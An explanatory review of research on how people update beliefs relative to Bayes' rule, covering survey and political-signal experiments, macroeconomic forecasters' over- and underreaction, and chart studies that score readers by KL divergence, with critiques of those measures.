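Suppose a vague forecast leads 40% of households to update and a precise one leads 60% to do so, and everyone who updates moves halfway to the forecast. The average weight on the forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A researcher looking only at averages would see the expected response to precision, although no household adjusts the size of its update to the quality of the evidence.

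### When the fact is about other people

Even a completely reliable statistic may not justify moving a belief all the way towards it. Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *How Do College Students Respond to Public Information about Earnings?*, gave college students true information about earnings in the population and observed how they revised their beliefs about their own future earnings. The students were substantially misinformed about population earnings and revised their beliefs sensibly. Their updates also depended on how specific and informative the fact was.

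A student who learns that graduates earn $10,000 less on average than she thought should lower her own expected earnings by that amount only if she had based them entirely on the average graduate's. If she already has a job offer, she may have no reason to lower them at all. The correct weight on the new information therefore depends on what each student knows about their own prospects, and a small revision is not necessarily underinference.

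Wiswall and Zafar found in *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2011) that students' beliefs about their own earnings were associated with their expectations about which subject they would choose.

### Political facts and signals of known reliability

*Learning Together Slowly* (Hill 2017) reports a 2015 experiment in which 990 Americans recruited online gave the probability that certain political statements were true, for example that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, during Barack Obama's first term. A computer then sent them four signals, one at a time, each indicating "true" or "false". Hill told participants that each signal had a three in four chance of being correct, so under Bayes' rule it should multiply or divide their odds by 3. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning small bonuses.

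Hill used the same kind of regression as in the urn experiments, with one weight for the signal and another for the previous belief. The weight on the signals was 0.73 overall, 1.06 for signals that agreed with a person's initial belief, and 0.59 for signals that disagreed with it. Hill concludes that people learn as cautious, modestly biased Bayesians.

But the weight on the previous belief was also well below 1, at 0.52 for agreeing signals and 0.60 for disagreeing ones. Together, the weights imply these typical answers after the first signal:

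| Initial belief | First signal | Bayes' rule | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Agrees | 82% | 80% |
| 60% | Disagrees | 33% | 40% |
| 90% | Agrees | 96% | 91% |
| 90% | Disagrees | 75% | 66% |

People with a weak opinion moved too little when a signal contradicted them, in line with Hill's conclusion, but people with a firm opinion moved too far because they gave little weight to their previous belief, which pulled their answers towards 50%. Some of this pull may be noise, since someone who typed 90% without much thought is likely to give a less extreme answer next time, whatever the signal.

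Partisans came about as close to Bayes' rule as everyone else. Among people who identified with or leaned towards a party, the weights were 1.04 for agreeing signals and 0.59 for disagreeing ones. On the statement about household income, which was true, Democrats' average belief rose from 50% to 70% and Republicans' from 63% to 74%, so the gap between them narrowed. However, people who vote in primaries were more biased than those who don't, and self-described liberals and conservatives were more biased than moderates.

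Participants were not unusually bad at learning about politics. They gave signals about their own score on a reasoning quiz a weight of 0.64. In a second experiment with 395 people, the weight was 0.70 for political statements and 0.85 for a statement about the length of a day in Qatar, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The weights again varied from person to person. Hill estimated a separate weight on the signals for each of 911 participants, and 63% of the weights were below 1. Each estimate used at most eight answers, so many of the differences between participants may be noise. In 24% of the political tasks, the participant gave the same answer throughout.

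Comparing averages can exaggerate the group's caution. The average belief in the statement about household income rose from 57.8% to 73.5%. Hill notes that three "true" signals and one "false" one should take a person from 57.8% to 92.5%. But three correct signals out of four was only the average, and some participants received four while others received two or fewer. If everyone had started at 57.8% and followed Bayes' rule exactly, their average final belief would have been about 83%. The group still fell short, but by about 10 percentage points instead of 19.

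### A sluggish average of Bayesian forecasters

Professional forecasters revise their predictions for growth, inflation and interest rates every few months, so researchers can observe many updates by the same people without running an experiment. The average of their predictions is the consensus forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested whether revisions of this consensus predict its later errors:

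outcome − new consensus = a + b × (new consensus − old consensus) + random error

If the consensus forecast reflects all available information, b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be above the consensus after it rises and below it after it falls, so the consensus has moved too little. A negative b means it has moved too far.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.23 (standard error 0.50) for US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. When forecasters raised the consensus by one point, inflation typically turned out about 1.2 points higher than the new consensus. A group of perfect Bayesians can produce this pattern, even though it looks like severe underinference.

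Suppose growth will be either 0% or 4%, with equal probability, so everyone starts with a forecast of 2%. Each forecaster then receives a private signal that is either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, again with equal probability. A signal of 6% can occur only if growth will be 4%, so under Bayes' rule the forecast rises to 4%. A signal of −2% can occur only if growth will be 0%, so the forecast falls to 0%. A signal of 2% is equally likely in both cases, so the forecast stays at 2%. The new forecast is always halfway between the original forecast and the signal.

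| Actual growth | Private signal | New forecast | Revision | Error (outcome − forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 4% | +2 | 0 |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 0 | +2 |
| 4% | Average: 4% | 3% | +1 | +1 |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 0 | −2 |
| 0% | −2% | 0% | −2 | 0 |
| 0% | Average: 0% | 1% | −1 | −1 |

When growth is 4%, half of a large group forecasts 4% and half forecasts 2%. The consensus rises from 2% to 3% and is still one point too low. When growth is 0%, the consensus falls to 1% and is one point too high. The error always equals the revision, so b is 1 for the consensus.

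For individuals, b is 0. Forecasters who revise by 2 points in either direction make no error, and those who do not revise are equally likely to be 2 points too low or too high. Knowing only how much a forecaster revised a prediction therefore does not help anyone improve it.

Each forecaster discounts their own signal because it is noisy. Averaging the forecasts removes the noise but keeps the discount, so the consensus moves too little. Someone who saw all the signals would know that the average signal was correct and would give it full weight. The pooling rules that preserve Bayes' rule do not prevent this underreaction, because they assume that everyone updates on the same data.

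If everyone gives the private signal a weight of G, the coefficient b on the consensus is (1 − G)/G. A weight of one half gives a coefficient of 1, as in the example, and an estimate of 1.23 implies a weight of about 0.45. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from roughly 0.25 to 2.2, so the weight could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the consensus would behave the same way if some forecasters learned the full news and the others ignored it. In the example, half would learn that growth will be 4% and half would stay at 2%, which gives the same consensus forecasts as the private signals. On this interpretation, an estimate of 1.23 implies that forecasters update every six to seven months on average.

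The chart experiments showed that a group's average update can match Bayes' rule even when most individuals' updates don't. Here, the average departs from the rule even when every individual follows it, so researchers need individual forecasts to tell whether forecasters process their information correctly.

### Individual forecasters often move too far

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the regression on both consensus and individual forecasts, using 22 series from two American surveys with about 40 forecasters each. If forecasters are Bayesian, the individual coefficient should be zero even when they have different information. But the coefficient for the pooled individual forecasts was negative in 14 series, while the consensus coefficient was positive in 17.

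| Quantity | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Ten-year US government bond yield | −0.02 | −0.19 |

A coefficient of −0.22 means that when a forecaster raises a prediction for GDP growth by one point, actual growth is on average 0.22 points below the new prediction. The forecaster should have raised the prediction by only 0.78 points. The overreaction is about twice as large for state and local government spending.

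For inflation, the subject of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's main estimate, the individual coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the consensus coefficient is large and positive. Bayesian forecasters with private information would produce this pattern. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, individual forecasters also revised too little, so differences in information cannot fully explain why the consensus adjusts slowly.

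Bordalo and colleagues use "diagnostic expectations" to explain why individual forecasters often overreact to news while the consensus forecast responds sluggishly. In this model, people exaggerate the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. After good news about growth, for example, they overestimate the chance of a boom. The researchers estimate that forecasters' reactions to news are roughly 50% stronger than Bayes' rule prescribes.

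In the growth example, such forecasters would give their signal a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. When growth is 4%, those who see 6% forecast 5%, and those who see 2% forecast 2%. The consensus rises 1.5 points to 3.5%, which is half a point too low, so its coefficient is +1/3. The forecasters who revise raise their forecasts by 3 points and end up 1 point too high, so the individual coefficient is −1/3. Each forecaster overreacts to their own signal while still not reacting to anyone else's.

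The model also helps explain the forecasts of bond yields. Forecasters all see the same market prices, so private information matters less, and averaging their forecasts does little to dampen the response to news. The consensus therefore moves nearly as much as it should, or even too much.

Random slips could also produce negative individual coefficients. If a forecaster accidentally enters a number one point too high, the revision rises by one point and the error (outcome minus forecast) falls by one. Bordalo and colleagues therefore compared revisions of forecasts for one quarter with errors in forecasts for another, and the coefficients remained strongly negative. This comparison addresses isolated slips, but not noise that shifts all of a forecaster's predictions at once. Sung argues that noisy information can explain the apparent contradiction between individual and consensus forecasts.

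The evidence about any particular forecaster is weaker, because the median forecaster participated for only about 16 quarters. For most quantities, 20% to 30% of forecasters had significantly negative coefficients and about 5% had significantly positive ones. For the rest, Bayesian updating cannot be ruled out.

### Unknown priors, private information and motives

Most forecasts are a single number, which does not show how firmly the forecaster believes it. Adjodah, Leng and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions*, collected 4,634 pairs of predictions about share, oil and gold prices from 2,037 finance professionals. Participants made a prediction, saw a chart of other people's predictions and six months of prices, and predicted again. If someone raises their prediction for a share index from 2,001 to 2,201, that could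 be a sensible revision of a vague guess or a large overreaction by someone who had been nearly certain.

Adjodah and colleagues had to approximate each person's prior distribution from one number. They also showed everyone both sources of information, because people usually see both in practice. As a result, they had to use models to infer which source had changed a prediction.

Private information also makes it hard to judge whether updates follow Bayes' rule. A forecaster may revise a prediction after speaking to a company, and a survey respondent may ignore a statistic because they already knew it. Armantier and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking people to guess the professional forecast before showing it to them. Someone who guessed correctly had little reason to update, but researchers could not tell from the guess what else that person knew about inflation.

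Forecasters may also report something other than their best estimate. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that if forecasters dislike changing their published forecasts, their revisions will be too small and b will be positive, even if they privately know the best forecast. Forecasters who want to stand out may exaggerate their private information and seem to overreact. Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction both in the survey that names forecasters and in the one that keeps them anonymous, so a desire for attention probably does not explain all of the overreaction.

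Even with complete priors, researchers would need to know how much people trusted the new information. Hill points out that any pattern of learning can fit Bayes' rule unless researchers measure or assume how reliable people thought the signals were. Stating the computer's accuracy mostly solved this problem in the experiment, but elsewhere people seldom receive news with a known error rate.

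## Deviation from Bayes' rule as a measure of understanding uncertainty

People who publish charts often want to know whether readers understand how much the data can tell them. In 2019, Kim and colleagues proposed measuring this by how far readers' updates depart from Bayes' rule. The procedure is the same as in their other chart experiments, but here they score the chart by the distance between each reader's posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives, usually reported as the log of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (log KLD).

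A short distance between a reader's updated beliefs and the normative posterior suggests that the reader gave the data about as much weight as they warrant. A designer choosing between two charts of the same data can then prefer the one that leaves readers' beliefs closer to their normative posteriors.

### How it differs from a chart-reading test

In a conventional test, people read a number off the chart. If the chart shows 17%, "17%" is the right answer whether the survey covered 158 people or 750,000. The Bayesian measure distinguishes these cases. A reader who concludes that the true share is between 12% and 23% has understood the chart well if it shows the small survey, but has missed most of the information if it shows the large one.

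The two approaches also give different results for someone with a firm opinion. Suppose a reader expects 30%, with as much confidence as 158 earlier cases would justify, and then sees the survey of 158 people. The prior and the data deserve equal weight, so the reader should end up at about 23.5%. A test that compares beliefs directly with the chart would count this as an error of more than six percentage points.

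This difference can change whether a chart is judged helpful or harmful. When Karduni and colleagues showed people correlations that contradicted their priors, those who saw a cone of uncertainty moved their beliefs less towards the data than those who saw only a line. If the goal is to match the data, the cone made people do worse. But the cone was the only display with which people's own priors predicted their final beliefs as well as a flat prior did, so Karduni and colleagues suggest it may have helped people balance old and new information.

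### An animated chart of possible results

Kim and colleagues tried out the measure in Study 3 of their 2019 paper, which compared the static icon charts from their earlier studies with hypothetical outcome plots. These are animations in which each frame shows a result that another sample of the same size might have produced. The frames changed every 400 milliseconds. For the survey in which 27 of 158 women said yes, the number of highlighted figures typically differed from 27 by about five. The chart for the 750,000 residents had about 1,250 icons, each representing 600 people. Sampling error there amounts to less than one icon, so the frames would hardly have differed.

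Half of the 800 participants saw the animation, and half stated a prior first. A regression estimated how each factor changed log KLD:

| Factor | Change in log KLD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Animated chart | −0.15 | −0.29 to −0.04 |
| Large dataset | +1.54 | +1.42 to +1.67 |
| Stating a prior first | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.10 |
| Spending more time on the data | −0.07 | −0.14 to +0.01 |

On the original scale rather than the log scale, the animation lowered the typical divergence by about 14%, while divergence was 4.7 times as high with the large dataset. The animation also brought the median implied sample size for the small survey close to the true 158, but for the large dataset the median reached only 734, about a thousandth of the true size. Someone who updates as if the dataset had 734 cases is still unsure by nearly two percentage points in either direction, although the animation's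 frames varied by less than a tenth of a point.

The animation probably helped the typical reader, but it is less clear what the reader learned. The frames show the spread directly, so a viewer can reproduce it without knowing why a sample of 158 leaves that much doubt. Researchers could test whether people had learned something about sampling by showing them a static chart with a different sample size afterwards.

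### Two aids based on the reader's own prior

In their 2020 experiment, Kim and colleagues used people's priors both to help them update and to score them. They recruited 4,800 American workers on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them one result on one topic.

The researchers chose the topics with the help of 200 other workers, who compared six subjects in pairs and picked the one whose data they thought someone was more likely to have manipulated. The workers were least suspicious of data on the share of assisted-living residents with dementia and most suspicious of data on the share of adults who think third-trimester abortion should be illegal in all circumstances. The main experiment used the published figures, 42% for dementia and 37% for abortion, and presented each as coming from either 158 or 5,208 people. Kim and colleagues chose the larger number because news reports often feature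 samples in the low thousands.

To state a prior, participants typed a best estimate and then narrowed a range on a slider until it matched their uncertainty. They then saw the data in one of four forms:

- **Point estimate:** the observed percentage, with the sample size in text.
- **Shaded interval:** the percentage with a 95% interval around it.
- **Analogy:** the shaded interval and a sentence comparing the information in the data with that in the person's prior. Someone whose prior was worth 10 cases would learn that a sample of 158 contained about 16 times as much information.
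- **Posterior display:** the shaded interval and a picture of the person's own normative posterior, with a short explanation.

Two other groups saw the point estimate or the shaded interval without stating a prior. With two topics and two sample sizes, this made 24 groups of 200 people. Everyone stated a posterior on the next screen and then rated how likely it was that someone had manipulated the data.

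Kim and colleagues compared each aid with the shaded interval, which they considered the best option for a designer who knows nothing about the reader. The percentages below give the chance that a randomly chosen person given the aid scored better than a randomly chosen person who saw only the shaded interval. If an aid had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Topic and sample size | Analogy | Posterior display |
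|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 158 | 57% | 59% |
| Dementia, 5,208 | No reliable effect | 56% |
| Abortion, 158 | 59% | 59% |
| Abortion, 5,208 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

For dementia with the small sample, the two aids lowered log KLD by 0.17 to 0.19. These gains are modest, especially for the posterior display, which showed participants the exact answer that would earn a perfect score, so anyone who remembered and copied it would have done very well. The shaded interval did not reliably improve on the plain percentage for either topic or sample size.

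### Better centres than spreads

Kim and colleagues also looked at the centre and spread of people's beliefs separately. In most groups, the most common result was a posterior mean within two percentage points of the normative one. People who saw the posterior display were the most likely to come this close, and those who saw only the point estimate were the least likely. People who saw the analogy were the most likely to overshoot the data. About 95% of participants had priors less certain than the data, so those who saw the analogy usually read that the data were many times more informative than their priors, and some may have overcorrected.

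The spreads were less accurate. Most participants ended with a variance 10% to 50% above the normative one. About 30% of those who saw a small sample were too certain, compared with fewer than 17% of those who saw a large one. Neither aid clearly improved the spread. The posterior display seems to have lowered log KLD mainly by improving people's best guesses, which makes log KLD a less convincing measure of how well people understand uncertainty. The analogy may have improved the spread for dementia with the small sample, since the centres there were no better than with the shaded interval.

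The contrast between centre and spread depends partly on the tolerances. Two percentage points is about half a standard deviation of the normative posterior for 158 cases but almost three for 5,208, so with the larger sample a person could count as close while confidently believing something that the data nearly rule out. By contrast, a variance 50% too large means a standard deviation only 22% too large.

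Across all participants, log KLD averaged 0.90 for small samples and 1.67 for large ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a conceptual replication of their earlier finding that people deviate more from Bayes' rule when samples are large.

### What KL divergence rewards

These averages are hard to interpret without knowing what sort of answer produces them, so the table below gives the approximate log KLD for several simple answers to the dementia question, assuming a flat prior and using the normative posterior as the target distribution.

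| Answer | 158 cases | 5,208 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct centre, standard deviation 20% too large | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Correct centre, but as uncertain as after 50 cases | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Correct spread, centre two percentage points off | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| "It could be anything from 0% to 100%" | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Average of all participants | 0.90 | 1.67 |

With the large sample, someone who has the right spread but answers 40% instead of 42% scores worse than someone who has learned nothing. Penalizing confident errors heavily makes sense if people have to bet on their beliefs, but a person who prefers round numbers may score very badly despite fully understanding what a sample of 5,208 can show. Because the measure is so sensitive to small errors, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior display's benefit for dementia with the large sample may be too small to matter in practice.

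The higher average for large samples therefore does not necessarily mean people made larger errors. A person with the correct spread would have to be nearly nine percentage points off to score 0.90 after 158 cases, but only about two points off to score 1.67 after 5,208.

The averages also fit poorly with the report that most people's variance was 10% to 50% too large. An error of that size adds less than 0.05 to the divergence, while the averages correspond to typical divergences of about 2.5 and 5.3. Most of the divergence must have come from errors in the centre or from people whose variance was much further off.

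By this calculation, the average participant did worse than someone who claimed complete ignorance. If the two distributions are swapped in the formula, however, claiming complete ignorance scores 3.9 for the small sample and 7.4 for the large one, far worse than the participants' averages. A measure of understanding should not depend so heavily on this technical choice. Log KLD is more useful for comparing two charts of the same data than for judging how much any reader understood or comparing samples of different sizes.

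### Different causes of the same distance

Even a perfect measure of distance from the normative posterior would not show why someone missed it. Someone who reacts to 158 cases as if there were 40 may have failed to understand how informative the data were, either because they misread the sample size or because they didn't know how much it should matter. But distrusting the survey or misjudging the slider could produce the same response without any such failure.

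Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, divide the ways of falling short of a rational decision-maker into four losses:

- **Prior loss:** the person starts from different beliefs than the researchers assume.
- **Receiver loss:** the person does not extract all the information from the display.
- **Updating loss:** the person combines the information with the prior incorrectly.
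- **Optimization loss:** the person gives an answer that does not follow from their beliefs, for example because of a lapse in attention or a confusing response scale.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four. Log KLD adds them together, but a designer who wants to improve a chart mainly needs to know about receiver loss.

Some of these losses would be easy to investigate. Researchers could ask participants afterwards how many people the data represented, to separate those who missed the number from those who noticed it but made little use of it.

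Errors in elicitation are harder to remove. Karduni and colleagues measured the same people's uncertainty in two ways, and the results agreed only weakly. The Bayesian measure uses two such answers from each person, a prior to calculate the normative posterior and a posterior to compare with it. With a large sample, an error in the elicited prior has little effect on the normative posterior because the data dominate, but an error in the elicited posterior always carries over fully into the measured deviation.

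### Distrust of the source

A person who doubts the data can appear not to understand it. Suppose someone has a vague prior, understands sampling perfectly, and thinks the method behind the dementia figure could be off by three percentage points. After 158 cases, this person would have an implied sample size of about 100 and a log KLD of −3.1. After 5,208 cases, the implied sample size would be about 257 and the log KLD roughly zero, which is a much worse score even though the person reasoned correctly both times.

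The 2020 experiment gives some evidence that distrust matters. More people gave their prior too much weight when the topic was abortion, and the abortion data with the large sample was the only case in which neither aid helped. A further analysis by Kim and colleagues partly supported the idea that participants discounted data they thought someone might have manipulated. But the introductory page attributed the dementia data to a national health agency and the abortion data to a media outlet, so the topic and the source changed together. People may also resist new information on abortion because they hold firm views about what others think, regardless of who conducted the poll.

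The timing of questions about trust also matters. Kim and colleagues asked after participants had seen the result, so a surprising figure could itself have made them suspicious. A rating given before the result appears would better indicate how much weight the person thought the source deserved. Researchers could then include that doubt in the likelihood and calculate a separate normative posterior for each level of trust. Kim and colleagues suggest models of this kind, but leave open when a distrustful reader should accept the data. A measure that adjusts for any amount of distrust would give a perfect score to someone who rejects a sound survey for no good reason.

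### Asking for a prior can change the update

To use the measure, researchers must ask people what they believe before showing them the data. Readers of a newspaper chart seldom have to state their beliefs first, and doing so could affect their updates in either direction. Kim and colleagues worried in 2019 that people who had just stated a prior might cling to it, which would exaggerate their insensitivity to large samples. There was no sign of this in Study 3, where stating a prior changed log KLD by only −0.04 and the interval included zero.

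In the larger experiment in 2020, groups that had stated priors came closer to Bayes' rule in the aggregate than groups that had not, for both topics and both sample sizes, which suggests that asking for a prior helps. Kim and colleagues had to assign a common prior to people who had not stated their own, which could make those people look less Bayesian. But with 5,208 cases, almost any reasonable prior leads to the same normative posterior, so the assigned prior can't explain much of the difference at that sample size.

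Thinking about their own uncertainty may have prepared people to notice the uncertainty in the data. They had also practised using the slider, which would make their second answer more accurate even if they understood the chart no better. *PriorWeaver* (2025), which presents a tool for data analysts to express their priors by building an example dataset, cites earlier evidence that making beliefs explicit improves recall and reflection. If stating their priors helped people, the measure may overestimate how well readers without that help understand the same chart.

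### Beliefs five minutes later

All these studies measure the posterior almost immediately after people see the data, when they may repeat it without having accepted it. Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023), in *Belief Decay or Persistence?*, tested whether beliefs drift back towards the prior after a short delay. They asked 101 people about three correlations, such as the one between time on social media and depression. Each person then saw a scatterplot of 50 points generated to contradict that person's prior. Participants stated their beliefs at once, played Tetris for five minutes, and stated them again.

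After five minutes, beliefs had not, on average, moved significantly back towards the prior, and people had become neither more nor less certain. Firmly held priors made no difference. The delay was short, though, and Gupta and colleagues recommend testing delays of days, weeks or months.

Individual answers moved a lot even though the average was stable. On a scale from −1 to +1, only 31% of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the first posterior, and 47% stayed within 0.1. Only 15 of 101 people showed the same pattern on all three topics: six moved towards their prior, four moved towards the data, and five kept their beliefs. About 11 would have done so by chance. Most of the movement therefore looks like noise, and a single posterior is an unreliable measure of one person's understanding.

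The measure can also give a good score to someone whose mind has not changed, if they report what the chart shows instead of what they believe. Participants explained in 12 of the 303 cases that they had forgotten the data or their earlier answer, and in four that they regretted going along with data they had not believed. They rated manipulation as likely or very likely in 153 cases and as unlikely in only 46. The data were in fact artificial, but many participants had still reported beliefs that matched the scatterplot.

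### More informative scores

The simplest way to make the scores easier to interpret is to report errors in the centre and spread separately, as Kim and colleagues did alongside log KLD. A chart that improves only people's best guesses would then not appear to have improved their understanding of uncertainty. Reporting implied sample size also helps, because a rise from 97 to 166 for a survey of 158 people is easier for most readers to understand than a fall of 0.15 in log KLD. Researchers should report the median and range of implied sample size as well as its mean.

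Kim and colleagues also point out that a series of updates from the same person can reveal faulty reasoning even when the prior is imprecise, for example if the person's beliefs keep shifting without becoming more certain. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a test. For a belief p about whether something is true, they measure movement as the sum of squared changes in p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). If people follow Bayes' rule and their initial beliefs are right on average, average movement should equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

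Suppose people start at 50% and receive two signals, each of which is correct 70% of the time. For Bayesians, belief movement and the reduction in uncertainty would both average 0.069. For people who treat the signals as 80% accurate, movement would average 0.139 but the reduction in uncertainty only 0.113, and this excess movement indicates overreaction. Researchers need only people's stated beliefs to calculate both measures, not the accuracy of the signals. But random slips also add movement, so noisy answers can look like overreaction.

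Repeated updates offer another way to measure how firm a prior is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged how often an AI system was correct at three tasks. Participants also said what they would believe after seeing one correct or one incorrect result. Someone who starts at 70% and would move to 73% after a correct result has a prior as strong as nine observed cases, since (6.3 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.73. The researchers then compared each actual change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes for a prior of that strength.

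This method avoids asking people to draw a distribution, but it assumes that the imagined update follows Bayes' rule. A person who always reacts too little would therefore seem to have a very firm prior, and their small updates would look correct. The method can show whether people react as they expected to, but it may miss an error they make in both the imagined and the real updates.

### Benchmarks based on decisions

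Another approach is to score people's decisions. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares participants with a hypothetical person who makes the best possible use of the available information. This person's expected score with a chart is called the benchmark, and their expected score without it is called the baseline. The difference is the value of the information in the chart.

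In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, someone must decide each day whether to salt a parking lot. They lose 10 points if they salt and the temperature stays above freezing, and 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes. The chance of freezing on a given day is equally likely to be 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. Someone without a forecast should never salt, and loses 8.0 points a day on average. Someone who sees the day's forecast should salt at the two higher probabilities, which reduces the average loss to 5.7 points. The forecast is therefore worth 2.3 points a day, and Wu and colleagues can express any participant's result as a share of that gain.

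How to interpret a good result can depend on the baseline. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used charts of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. The original researchers reported that, with one type of chart, about 80% of decisions achieved more than 90% of the best possible payoff. But a rational person who never looked at a chart could have achieved between 90% and 96% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scenario. Log KLD has no such baseline unless researchers also report the score for someone who learns nothing.

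The framework also separates two kinds of loss. Suppose a participant says 10% whenever the true probability is 20%, and 30% whenever it is 60%. The answers are wrong, but they still distinguish the two situations, so someone who knew the participant's habits could convert them into the correct probabilities. Wu and colleagues call the loss that this correction would remove "optimization loss", and the loss that would remain "belief loss".

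They applied this to an experiment in which people looked at charts of predicted scores in a fantasy sports game. Participants decided whether to pay for a new player and estimated the probability that the team would score higher with that player than without. Their decisions were close to the benchmark. Their probability estimates scored much worse, but improved considerably after translation. People had taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it as a probability. The same may be true of people who express their uncertainty with a slider, in which case log KLD would underestimate what they understood.

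The framework cannot be applied directly to Kim and colleagues' experiments. If everyone in a study sees the same data once, a rational person who knows the design already knows the answer, so the benchmark and the baseline are identical. To use the framework, researchers would have to show each person several results with different percentages and sample sizes. Hullman and colleagues add that participants need enough information to work out the best answer, including how the researchers generated the data and how they will score the responses. They reviewed studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that, of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

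Meeting these requirements would remove much of the ambiguity about priors and trust, but a fully specified task replaces what readers already believe about a real subject with a prior chosen by the researcher. Kim and colleagues' proposal is appealing because it takes account of those existing beliefs. Hullman and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which researchers first collect people's own predictions and then treat them as one of the sources of information. The best answer then depends on how accurate such predictions usually are, so a person with a confident but poorly founded prior would have to give it less weight than it would get if Bayes' rule were applied to the prior as stated.
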